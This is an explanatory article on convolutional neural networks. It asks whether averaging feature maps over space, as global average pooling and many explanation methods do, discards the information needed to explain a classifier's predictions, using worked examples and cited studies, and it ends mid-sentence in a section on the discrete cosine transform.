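# Does averaging feature maps over space discard information needed to explain a convolutional network?

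## What is a feature map, and what does averaging it mean?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, whose layers apply small learned filters at every position of their input. A CNN that classifies images takes a photograph and outputs one raw score, or logit, for each category, such as "garden spider" or "tabby cat". The many layers in between produce grids of numbers, and researchers trying to explain CNNs mostly study what those grids represent and how they lead to the scores. Many explanation methods first simplify each grid to its average and treat that number as the grid's contribution. Whether this is harmless depends on what the grids contain and what the network does with them next.

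### From filter to feature map

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A filter is a much smaller grid, such as 3 by 3, whose weights the network learns in training. The computer lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. A large sum means that the patch of image under the filter matches the pattern in the weights. Most networks then set negative sums to zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map.

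Kelleher and Dobnik (2018), in *What is not where*, describe a feature map as a group of artificial neurons that share one set of weights, each connected to a different patch of the image. Because the weights are shared, a filter that responds to the shape of an eye in the centre of the image also does so in the top right corner, without the network having to learn the shape twice. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, give a one-dimensional example. Their input is the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their filter is 1, 0, 1, which adds the number under its left end to the number under its right end. The feature map is 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0.

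A layer has many filters, and each one, called a channel, produces its own feature map. The layer's output is therefore a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth equal to the number of channels. A filter in the next layer spans all the channels beneath it, so it can respond to combinations of earlier patterns, which is how features become more specific with depth. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) describes early layers as capturing edges, blobs and changes of contrast, middle layers as combining these into textures or repeated stripes, and deep layers as holding whatever best separates the classes. It also cautions that a single filter typically does not correspond to a single human concept, because the evidence spreads over many channels and layers.

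While features get more specific, the maps get coarser. Some layers move their filter two pixels at a time (a "stride" of two), and pooling layers replace each small neighbourhood by one value, often its maximum. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes through these sizes:

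| Grid | Channels | Numbers in the block | Positions per channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 | 12,544 |
| 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 3,136 |
| 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 784 |
| 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 | 196 |
| 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 | 49 |

The pattern is partly meant to limit computation. Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the number of filters whenever the side of the grid halved, which kept the computing time per layer about the same.

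Each cell of the final 7 by 7 grid can in principle depend on every pixel of the photograph, not only on the tile at the same position. The region of the input that can affect a response is called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the field's size from the filter widths and strides. Starting from one pixel, each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers below it. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters at stride one therefore give a field 5 pixels across, or 7 if the lower layer has a stride of two. For ResNet-50 the field is 483 pixels across, and neighbouring fields are 32 pixels apart. The image is only 224 pixels wide, so the field of every cell covers all of it.

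Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian from the centre of the receptive field, because central pixels reach the output along many more paths than pixels at the edge. The region with real influence widens with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field widens linearly. The proofs cover simplified networks, but experiments with random weights and the usual nonlinearities gave nearly the same shape. Each cell of the final grid therefore covers a blurred window that overlaps its neighbours, so it gives only a rough location. Its value may already reflect how things are arranged inside the window, such as an eye above a mouth, and averaging over cells cannot undo that.

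### Why anyone would average

The spatial mean of a feature map is the sum of its responses divided by the number of positions. For the last layer of ResNet-50, this means adding 49 numbers and dividing by 49 for each channel, which reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048. After averaging, a map with a response of 49 in one cell and zero elsewhere is indistinguishable from a map with a response of 1 in every cell. *Wise-SrNet* (2021), which proposes a replacement for averaging, points out that the loss grows with the size of the grid, since each mean on a 16 by 16 grid replaces 256 values. These figures count the numbers removed but don't show whether the network had any use for them.

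The case for averaging depends on two properties. A function is translation equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, and translation invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. In the notation of the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), where T is the shift, these are f(Tx) = T f(x) and f(Tx) = f(x). Convolution is equivariant. If we shift the toy input above one place to the right, the feature map becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, which is the original map shifted one place to the right. A classifier should instead be invariant, because moving a cat within the frame doesn't change the correct label.

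Averaging seems to turn a feature map that shifts with the image into a value that stays the same. Both toy maps add up to 6 and have a mean of 0.75. Azulay and Weiss (2018) give the general argument in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* If translating the image only translates the response map, the two maps hold the same numbers in different places, so their sums are equal. Global average pooling (GAP) builds averaging into a network as a layer that replaces each feature map with its spatial mean. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed GAP as a substitute for the large fully connected layers that used to end a CNN. The paper listed as one advantage that GAP "sums out the spatial information" and so makes the network more robust to translations.

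This argument can fail when the stride is greater than one. With a stride of two, the toy filter skips every other position. The map for the original input is then 0, 1, 1, 0, with a mean of 0.5. Shifting the input by one place gives 0, 0, 2, 2 and doubles the mean to 1, while shifting it by two places gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and a mean of 0.5 again. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, traced the same effect through VGG, an older family of CNNs, and found that equivariance to arbitrary shifts is lost at the first downsampling step. After that, equivariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the accumulated stride, which doubles with each further step.

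How much this matters in a trained network depends on how one measures it. Azulay and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift can change the predicted class in up to 30 percent of images, but they tested the networks on shrunken images on an artificial canvas, a format absent from their training data. On ordinary crops of photographs, the rate for three common architectures was between 5 and 14 percent. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that GAP greatly improves the translation invariance of VGG-type networks, but that accuracy still varies periodically with the shift, peaking where the shift lines up with the pooling stride.

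Image borders can also change the mean. If the toy input moves a third place to the right, even without a stride, part of the response falls off the end of the map, which then adds up to 4. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that networks can exploit such edge effects to encode absolute position. So averaging provides much of the invariance its designers expected, but it does not guarantee that the mean stays the same when the input shifts.

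### Averaging by the network and averaging by the explainer

Averaging can happen in two places. One is inside the network, as a layer present throughout training. At the end of ResNet-50, GAP reduces the 7 by 7 grid to 2,048 means, and a linear head, a layer that computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each class, turns the means into 1,000 logits. Training adjusts all the earlier filters to work through those means. Newer designs also use this arrangement. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), the network first scores a list of human-named concepts and then classifies from the scores. Each concept's score is the average of its own map of spatial evidence, so it can be split exactly into a share for each position.

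Averaging can also happen inside an explanation method applied to a trained network. That network may not average at the layer in question, or at all. AlexNet and VGG pass their last feature maps to fully connected layers, which, as Kayhan and van Gemert note, can learn a separate weight for each location. ResNet-50 averages only its last grid. Its 14 by 14 maps pass through more 3 by 3 filters, whose output depends on which responses are neighbours. A method that averages those maps produces 1,024 numbers that the network does not compute when making its prediction.

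Explainers also differ in what they average. *ConEx* (2026) starts from a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. It averages the vector over space, leaving one weight per channel, "independent of spatial location", and uses these weights to draw a heatmap. The heatmap still contains spatial information because the feature maps themselves are not averaged. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) studies two networks with spatial outputs, one that labels image regions and one that locates objects. To rank feature maps by importance, the paper adds up each map's relevance over all positions, which within a layer gives the same order as averaging. It then deletes or inserts whole maps in that order and measures how much the prediction changes.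 Rankings from gradients and from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output score back through the layers, did well, while rankings from plain activation were only slightly better than random. So even in these networks, a single number per map can identify influential channels, provided that it measures relevance. Because the experiment deletes or inserts only whole maps, it does not show whether the layout inside a map mattered.

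### What the mean is supposed to stand for

Spielman and Zwolak write that the vector of pooled values "summarizes the presence and strength of the learned features across the entire image". This is a fair first description of GAP, but explanation methods that work with means depend on the stronger claim that a channel's spatial mean summarises its contribution to what the network does. Presence and contribution can differ, because a feature map may contain a layout that no later layer uses, and a later layer may use a layout that the explanation leaves out.

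The claim also depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a particular photograph got the label "garden spider". A global explanation describes what the network has learned in general, such as which patterns a channel responds to across thousands of images. Explanations also differ in whether they show what the network responds to or where it appears in the image. A saliency map, a heatmap over one image, is local and mainly shows where. Activation maximisation, the search for an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, is global and mainly shows what. A list of channel means doesn't directly show what or where. It ranks channels by average activation, and somebody still has to find out what each channel responds to.

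How much location matters depends on the task. Using published examples of automatic image captions, Kelleher and Dobnik argue that captioning systems capture which objects are present but not where they are relative to one another. They also observe that each pooling layer discards more information about location. A system may not need that information to assign a class label, but it does need it to tell whether the phrase "the cup to the left of the plate" fits an image.

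Spatial arrangement includes both where responses lie in the frame and where they lie relative to one another. Spielman and Zwolak sorted images of ultracold atom clouds by the type of dip in their density, using an interpretable model that adds up one learned curve per measured feature and a few curves for pairs of features. The curve for the dip's position was almost flat, but the dip's depth in the top half of the cloud and its depth in the bottom half pushed the classification in different directions, and the imbalance between them was a key signal. Averaging the depth over the whole cloud would erase that imbalance, while the loss of position would matter little. The model is not a CNN, so the example only illustrates what information the task requires.

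Three tests can settle whether a feature map's mean is enough in a given case. The first is whether the mean determines the output, so that any two feature maps with equal means lead to equal scores. This depends on the architecture and can be checked with algebra. Class activation mapping, an early heatmap method, builds on a case where it is true. If the mean does not determine the output, the second test is whether the network uses the spatial arrangement that the mean omits, since it may have learned to ignore it. An experiment can check this, for instance by permuting the positions within the maps and seeing whether accuracy drops. The third test is whether the explanation misleads the reader without the omitted information. This can happen even if the network itself averages its feature maps. For example, the means may reproduce the score for "garden spider" exactly and still leave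 the reader believing that the evidence came from the spider, when it came from the web.

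## When is the average exactly what the network uses?

Many image classifiers compute every class score from the means of the last feature maps alone, so those means determine the output. The algebra that shows this also gives each position in the grid its own score, which lets us see what went into the average.

### How classifiers came to end in an average

The fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet and VGG are very large. In VGG-11, a small member of the VGG family, one of these layers has 25,088 × 4,096 weights and takes up almost 400 megabytes, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

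*Network In Network*, the 2013 paper by Min Lin, Qiang Chen and Shuicheng Yan that proposed GAP, removed these layers. Its last convolutional layer produces one feature map per category, and the means of those maps go straight into the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Because there is no linear head, the mean of the "cat" map is the logit for "cat". Lin, Chen and Yan argued that this pushes each map to become a "confidence map" for its category, and that averaging cannot overfit because it has no weights to learn. They also described GAP as a heavily constrained fully connected layer. Each output has equal, fixed weights on the positions of its own map and zero weight on everything else.

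"Network in Network" compared global average pooling (GAP) with a layer free to learn any weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Replacing GAP with that layer raised the error rate from 10.41 to 11.59 percent, or to 10.88 percent with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. Being able to weight positions differently therefore did not improve the network's accuracy, at least on images of this size.

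ResNet-type classifiers keep the averaging but don't need one map per category, because their linear head can combine the averages. ResNet-50's head needs about 2 million weights to score the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Wise-SrNet* calculates that connecting every number in the final grid directly to the categories would take about 100 million. The DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet and EfficientNet families also use GAP, so the algebra below applies to many common image classifiers.

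### Averaging before or after scoring

Take one class. Let f_c(p) be the response of channel c at position p, let w_c be the head's weight on that channel, and let b be the constant for the class. If the grid has N positions, the spatial mean of channel c is m_c = (1/N) Σ_p f_c(p), and the logit is

z = Σ_c w_c m_c + b.

Writing out the mean gives

z = Σ_c w_c (1/N) Σ_p f_c(p) + b.

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so we can add up the channels first:

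z = (1/N) Σ_p Σ_c w_c f_c(p) + b.

Finally, b equals the average of N copies of itself, so it can move inside the average:

z = (1/N) Σ_p [ Σ_c w_c f_c(p) + b ].

The bracket is the local logit at position p, which is the score the linear head would give if it received only the responses at that position. The image's logit is exactly the average of the local logits. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, calls the whole grid of local logits the dense readout. For ResNet-50, it has 49 positions and 1,000 classes. Anyone can compute it from a trained network, without retraining, by applying the existing head at each position.

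The final-layer means therefore determine the logits. Two photographs with the same 2,048 means get the same 1,000 logits, however different they look. Shuffling the 49 responses within each final feature map, even in a different order for each map, would not change any logit. The logits can still depend on where things appear in the photograph, because earlier layers may have encoded position in which channels respond.

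The equality holds for logits but not for probabilities, because the softmax is not linear. It also requires a linear head. If the head after GAP is nonlinear, the means still determine the logits, because the head receives nothing else, but the logits are no longer averages of local logits. Karjauv trained two versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, one with a linear head and one with a three-layer nonlinear head. Accuracy was slightly higher with the nonlinear head, at 71.4 percent compared with 70.5. But when each head was applied to individual cells on the labelled object, the linear head picked the right class in 52.8 percent of them and the nonlinear head in only 16.3 percent. Karjauv suggests that the nonlinear head may rely on combinations of cues that come together only after pooling. A grid of local scores from such a network may still be informative, but it isn't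 a breakdown of the prediction.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned the identity into a heatmap. Their class activation map (CAM) for a class assigns each position p the value

M(p) = Σ_c w_c f_c(p),

which is the local logit without the constant. They wrote the derivation with sums in place of means and set b to zero, having found that it hardly affected accuracy, so in their notation the map adds up exactly to the class score. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph and laying it on top gives the familiar picture of a warm patch over the dog's head. Leaving out b makes no difference to the pattern within one class's map. It does matter when comparing two classes at the same position, which the dense readout allows and a single CAM does not.

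To use the method on AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet (another early CNN), Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them. They replaced the last layers with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer, GAP and a linear head, then continued training on 1.3 million images. Most of the networks lost only one or two points of accuracy, but AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and two extra convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9. To locate objects, they drew a box around the largest region where the map exceeded 20 percent of its maximum. A photograph counted as correct if one of five guesses had both the right category and a good enough box. By this measure, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had an error rate of 43.0 percent, against 50.6 percent for boxes drawn from gradients of the original GoogLeNet. The grid just before the average therefore contains usable information about where objects are,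 even though the network was trained only on image labels.

CAM became the usual starting point for locating objects without location labels, and *CAM Back Again* (2024) still describes it as a common baseline. Claims to have improved on it need some care. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that later methods tuned their settings with full location labels, which the task is supposed to do without. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, two related heatmap methods, use gradients instead of the head's weights, so they also work on networks with different heads.

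M(p) is exact for a cell of the feature-map grid but only approximate for the matching tile of the photograph, because the cell's receptive field usually extends far beyond that tile. BagNets, which are CNNs built with small receptive fields, are an exception.

### Equal means from different evidence

Suppose that the final grid has only four cells and the network has to choose between two classes.

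| Class | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean (logit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Web | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The network outputs "web", although cell 1 favours "spider" by five points. If the spider row were 2, 2, 2, 2 instead, the logits would still be 2 and 3 and the output would still be "web", but no cell would favour "spider". In the original grid, the network detected a spider in one cell and averaging diluted the signal. In the changed grid, every cell has only weak evidence for a spider. Someone trying to fix the error would want to know which happened, but the logits are the same in both cases, and the channel means behind them can be too.

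Multiplying each channel's mean by its weight correctly gives that channel's contribution to the logit. If the two grids have the same channel means, they also have the same contributions, so this breakdown cannot distinguish them. The means are enough to compute the score here, but not to identify which evidence produced it.

Dilution gets worse as the grid grows. Suppose "web" scores 3 in every cell and "spider" scores zero in all but one. For "spider" to win, its score in that cell must be above 12 in the four-cell grid and above 147 in ResNet-50's 49-cell grid. Whether losing is a mistake depends on the label one wants, since "web" may be the right label for a photograph that is mostly web.

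### What the cells of trained classifiers contain

The example raises the question of how often real networks detect an object locally and then lose it in the average. Karjauv approaches this through multiple-instance learning, in which each training label applies to a whole bag of examples, without indicating which of them justify it. Here the photograph is the bag, the vectors of responses at the 49 positions are the examples, and GAP is the rule that a bag's score is the mean of its examples' scores. The equivalence is algebraic, except that Karjauv treats the positions as independent, although their receptive fields overlap. It is useful because it presents the mean as one rule among several, and researchers in multiple-instance learning already know that the mean does badly when only a few examples in the bag matter.

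Karjauv computed dense readouts for five classifiers trained on ImageNet: the CNNs EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, the transformer Swin-B, and MaxViT-B, which combines convolution with attention, the method transformers use to exchange information across the image. All five average over a 7 by 7 grid. A cell counted as foreground if it overlapped one of ImageNet's boxes around the labelled objects, and as background otherwise. Karjauv also covered the object and ran the network again. The table gives the percentage of images in each case.

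| Model | True class in top five for the image | True class first in some foreground cell | True class first in some background cell | Same, with object covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet | 94.3 | 93.7 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 96.7 | 94.7 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 96.4 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 96.9 | 94.8 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

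ResNet-50's top prediction for the whole image is right on 80.3 percent of these photographs, while at least one foreground cell has the right class on 94.3 percent. The gap is much wider on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers usually misclassify. ResNet-50 is right on 7.2 percent of those images, but the true class ranks first in at least one cell on 38.9 percent. Karjauv takes this to suggest that many of the failures "arise during spatial aggregation".

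However, this comparison favors the cells. The averaged score gives one prediction per image, while the cells can give up to 49 different ones, and only one has to be correct. A fairer test allows the averaged score several predictions too. On ordinary ImageNet, this removes the gap. In all five models, the true class is among the five highest averaged scores slightly more often than it is predicted by at least one foreground cell. So when the average ranked the wrong class first, it usually still ranked the true class near the top.

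On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's top-five accuracy is 24.8 percent, 14 points below the share of images on which at least one cell predicts the true class. The gaps for the other four models are about 8 to 14 points. This is better evidence that averaging hides information, though checking each cell still allows 49 guesses instead of five. Karjauv also reports that the true class is among the top five of at least one cell on 66.9 percent of images, but this is weak evidence because it allows up to 245 guesses.

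A hit can also come from the background. With the object covered, ResNet-50 still assigned the true class to some background cell on 28.7 percent of ImageNet photographs. This may be partly because standard classifiers have no "none of these" category, so they have to assign some class to every patch of sky or grass. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes with only 80 categories, Karjauv trained a linear head on a frozen ResNet-50. The true class appeared in some foreground cell on 87.1 percent of images, and in some background cell on 77.4 percent even after the objects were gone. Context can suggest the class, as a kitchen makes a microwave likely, so not all of these hits are accidents, even though the network isn't recognizing the object itself. ImageNet-A has no boxes, so we can't tell how many of its 38.9 percent fall on the object.

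Covering an object can itself change the labels a network gives to the background. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled the spider's cells "garden spider" and the surrounding cells "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a mask, several web cells switched to "garden spider". In this photograph the mask seems to have caused the switch, rather than the network inferring the missing spider from its web. When Karjauv used an image generator to paint the spider out, the web cells stayed "spider web". Adding the same mask to the spiderless picture made them switch again, and changing the mask's colour made no difference. Some of the background hits in the covered images may therefore be artefacts. The image-level answer was "garden spider" with and without the mask, so the change was visible only in the grid.

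The ImageNet-A result lacks a control, such as how often a comparable class that is not in the photograph comes first in some cell. Averaging is also to blame for a failure only if another rule would have succeeded without knowing the answer. Picking the highest local score might correctly identify the spider in one image but choose a class based on a random patch of background in the next. The true class often comes first in some cell, but the share of errors that averaging caused remains unknown.

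Karjauv's synthetic experiment avoids most of these problems. Each image contained three to five symbols from a set of 20 and was labelled with only one of them, chosen at random. A network that recognises every symbol must still guess which one is the label, so its expected accuracy is about 26 percent. ResNet-18 scored about 26 percent. But when Karjauv applied its head to each cell separately, it predicted a symbol visible there for 94 percent of the cells on symbols. This test scores every foreground cell rather than only the best one, so extra guesses cannot explain the result. The network had learned to recognise the symbols separately, although this was barely detectable from its image-level accuracy.

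### Small regions

A channel that responds in only a few positions has a small mean, even if those responses are strong. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim) gives an example of two channels in a bird classifier. One responds to the head and peaks at 64.7, and the other responds to the body and peaks at 59.2. Because the head is small, its channel has a mean of only 2.5, compared with 9.9 for the body's channel. Training compensates by giving the head's channel a weight of 0.04 and the body's a weight of 0.01, so they add 0.100 and 0.099 to the logit.

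Averaging does not simply ignore small parts, because the linear layer can let a small part affect the score as much as a large one, provided that the part is small in most images. In the heatmap, the head's peak then becomes 64.7 × 0.04, or about 2.6, and the body's about 0.6, so a box drawn around the hottest region covers the head and misses the rest of the bird. Bae and colleagues call the head "overstated", which is fair if the aim is to outline the bird. The map is still a correct account of the score, since each head cell does add more than each body cell, though there are fewer head cells.

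A fixed weight cannot compensate when the same kind of evidence varies in size from image to image. Medical images are the clearest case, since a tumour may fill much of a scan or a tiny part of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An annotation-free whole-slide training approach to pathological classification of lung cancer types*, trained ResNet-50 on microscope slides of lung tissue, each 21,500 pixels on a side, with only the whole-slide diagnosis as a label. At the usual spacing of 32 pixels per cell, each mean covers some 450,000 positions. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.65 for one cancer type and 0.56 for the other with GAP, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 with global max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each map.

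That is a large difference from changing one layer, but it mixes two effects. Averaging may have removed evidence that was in the grid, or spread the training signal too thinly for the filters to learn to detect tumours. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* by leaving the networks unchanged. They altered tiny areas of chest X-rays, some only 4 pixels across, and trained a simple classifier to tell altered images from clean ones. The classifier performed at or near chance when given the network's summary vector for the whole image, with AUCs between 0.500 and 0.524. It was almost perfect when given the cells that overlapped the alteration, taken from the same run of the network. Averaging over all cells did no better than the summary vector on the finest alterations, though it did better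 on some larger ones.

Those networks were transformers. The only CNN control was a ResNet-50, whose summary vector also performed at chance. The near-perfect result also depends on someone pointing to the right cells, which a doctor looking for an unknown lesion cannot do. The experiment shows that the information is lost at the pooling step, but not how to avoid losing it.

### Other ways to pool

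Most replacements for GAP are still averages, but with unequal weights, as *Weakly Supervised Lesion Localization With Probabilistic-CAM Pooling* (2020) observes in a comparison of pooling layers. Max pooling puts all the weight on one position, while top-k pooling divides it equally among the k highest-scoring positions. Applied to the local logits in the spider example, top-k pooling gives "spider" a score of 8 for k = 1 and 4 for k = 2, both above the 3 for "web". At k = 3 the score falls to 2.67 and the output becomes "web". The local logits are the same in all three cases, so the output depends on k, which the designer chooses according to how large they expect a spider to be.

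Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) used this approach for mammograms in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*. Their network produces a map of 46 by 30 cells for each type of lesion and averages only the top t percent of cells. They rejected GAP because most cells show background and would dilute the prediction. They rejected max pooling because it sends the training signal through a single cell, which made learning slow and unstable. The best t is hard to know in advance. In a follow-up, *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2021), predicted and actual lesions overlapped most when t was 30 percent for malignant lesions and 20 percent for benign ones, though the differences were small compared with the variation between images. *Local Extremum Mapping for Weak Supervision Learning on Mammogram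 Classification and Localization* lets the number of selected regions vary from image to image. With ResNet-18, its method had a far higher AUC than the other pooling methods tested and about the same accuracy as the best of them.

The evidence is less one-sided for ordinary photographs. Bae and colleagues average each channel only over positions where its response exceeds a fixed fraction of its maximum. With VGG-16, this raised accuracy on a dataset of 200 bird species from 70.0 to 74.9 percent, and the share of birds both named and located correctly from 37.1 to 48.5 percent. With a ResNet-50 variant, their full method improved localisation but lowered accuracy on the birds by about a point. In *Top-GAP*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) combined top-k pooling with a penalty that pushes unneeded cells towards zero, and reported up to 5 percent higher accuracy on datasets such as Waterbirds,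 which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. They also enlarged the final grid and reported only the best k for each measure, so the pooling rule alone may account for less of the gain.

Average pooling sometimes works better than max pooling. Zhou and colleagues argued that GAP encourages a network to detect the whole object because every weak cell lowers the score, whereas a high score under max pooling requires only one distinctive part. Their GoogLeNet classified almost equally well with either, but its top-five localisation error was 43.0 percent with GAP and 45.3 percent with max pooling. *Comparative architectural evaluation of CNN models with alternative classifiers*, which detects damaged vegetation in drone images, reports an accuracy of 92.6 percent with GAP and 91.1 percent with max pooling. Such damage can spread over much of an image, so a mean suits it. *AgroVisNet* (2026),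 a classifier of crop diseases, computes both the mean, for diffuse conditions such as nutrient deficiency, and the maximum, for local ones such as scab.

*Wise-SrNet* learns a separate weight for every position in every channel. This raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percent on images of 224 by 224 pixels and by 3 to 26 percent on indoor scenes of 512 by 512 pixels. The gain suggests that those networks could use spatial information that a plain mean discards, although it may also have come from the extra layer making training easier.

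Once a network uses max, top-k or position-weighted pooling, two feature maps with the same mean can produce different logits, so an explainer can no longer assume that the spatial means determine the score. With GAP and a linear head they do, and the dense readout also shows where in the image the score came from.

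## What does the average discard, and what survives it?

A classifier that ends in global average pooling and a linear head computes its scores from the means of its final feature maps, so averaging those maps discards no information the scores need. It does discard almost everything else about each map. At earlier layers, averaging can also remove information that the scores depend on. An object's position in the frame sometimes survives averaging, even though it would be expected to disappear.

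### Different maps with the same mean

The mean of a map with H rows and W columns is a linear function of its H × W numbers, so two maps have the same mean exactly when their difference sums to zero. In a 7 by 7 map, one can change 48 of the 49 cells by any amount and restore the mean by adjusting the last one, so the mean fixes only one of the map's 49 degrees of freedom.

Here are three 4 by 4 maps with a mean of 1, followed by the mirror image of the third.

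| Map | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 in one cell, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 16 | 3.87 |
| 1 in every cell | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 in the left half, 0 in the right half | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 in the left half, 2 in the right half | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The standard deviation measures how far the cells typically lie from the mean. In the top map, one cell lies 15 above the mean and fifteen cells lie 1 below it, so the average squared distance is (15² + 15 × 1²) / 16 = 15, and the standard deviation is √15 ≈ 3.87.

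The maximum and the standard deviation can distinguish a concentrated response from a uniform one, but not the map with 2s on the left from the map with 2s on the right. Nor can the median, the range or the complete histogram, because mirroring a map moves its values without changing them. All 12,870 ways to place eight 2s in sixteen cells, including a checkerboard, have the same histogram, so statistics of this kind can describe how strong and how unequal the responses were, but not where they were.

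The mean does limit the individual responses if the network has set all negative ones to zero. The maximum then lies between the mean and the mean multiplied by the number of cells. The uniform map and the map with a single 16 are at the two ends of that range. The mean determines the whole map only when it is zero, because every cell must then be zero. On a 7 by 7 grid, a mean of 0.1 rules out any response above 4.9. On a 56 by 56 grid, the same mean allows a peak of 313.6, so the mean limits the peak much less in an early layer than in the last one.

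### Which features occur together

Averaging each map separately also discards which channels respond at the same place. Suppose a grid has two cells, channel A responds to red, and channel B responds to round shapes. A tomato in the left cell activates both channels there. A red wall on the left with a white ball on the right activates A on the left and B on the right. The two images can have the same channel averages.

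| Image | A | B | Means of A and B | ReLU(A + B − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Red wall and white ball | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The means of A and B are the same for both images. The last column shows a unit in the next layer that adds the two responses at each position, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). This unit responds only to the tomato. If the score for "tomato" depends on this unit, the two images get different scores despite their identical means.

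Applying a nonlinear layer to the channel means generally gives a different result from averaging the layer's outputs. With a mean of 0.5 for each channel, the unit gives ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0. This matches the unit's actual mean for the wall and the ball, but its actual mean for the tomato is 0.5.

Applying ReLU to the mean input can underestimate the mean output but never overestimate it. ReLU(x) is never below x or zero, so the mean output is never below the mean input or zero, and ReLU of the mean input is the larger of those two. The two results are equal only if the inputs do not include both positive and negative values. After further layers, the error can go in either direction because some of their weights are negative.

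With filters alone, the means of the feature maps would largely determine the mean output. Without the ReLU, A + B − 1 averages to zero for both images, which is the mean of A plus the mean of B minus 1. A 3 by 3 filter combines neighbouring cells, but its mean output still equals its mean input times the sum of its weights if it moves one cell at a time and we ignore the borders, because each weight is then applied to every cell exactly once. But CNNs apply a ReLU or something similar after most of their filters. ResNet-50 applies several more of these after its 14 by 14 maps, so the means of those maps do not determine the network's output.

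The example also shows how information about arrangement can survive averaging. The unit's own map has a mean of 0.5 for the tomato and 0 for the other image, so averaging one layer later still distinguishes the images. Averaging a layer's maps discards the information in their arrangement, but not what earlier layers have already turned into a separate channel.

A network can also keep track of which features coincide and still end with an average. *Deep Mean Maps* (Oliva, Sutherland and colleagues, 2015) treats the final grid as a collection of vectors, one per position, each listing the responses of all channels there. GAP keeps only the mean of these vectors. The paper's layer first passes each vector through thousands of cosine functions with random frequencies and then averages the results. In the tomato example, a simpler function would be enough, because the product A × B averages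 0.5 for the tomato and 0 for the wall and the ball.

With enough such functions, the averages identify the collection of vectors exactly or almost exactly. They still don't record where the vectors were, so two pictures whose final grids are mirror images of each other would have the same averages. Oliva and colleagues reported gains of one or two percentage points on some tasks. Accuracy rose from 47.5 to 49.0 percent on a collection of 205 kinds of scene with GoogLeNet, and from 37.0 to 38.6 percent on photographic styles with a variant of AlexNet. On painting styles, however, the GoogLeNet version that did best in validation scored slightly below the original in the test. The successful versions also changed other layers, so the richer averages may not account for all of the gains.

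### The mean as the lowest frequency

One can also write a feature map as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat one to rapid alternation. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG files use to compress photographs, measures how much of each pattern a map contains. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FcaNet*, used it to describe what averaging leaves out. If x(i, j) is the response in row i and column j, counting from zero, the component with vertical frequency h and horizontal frequency w is

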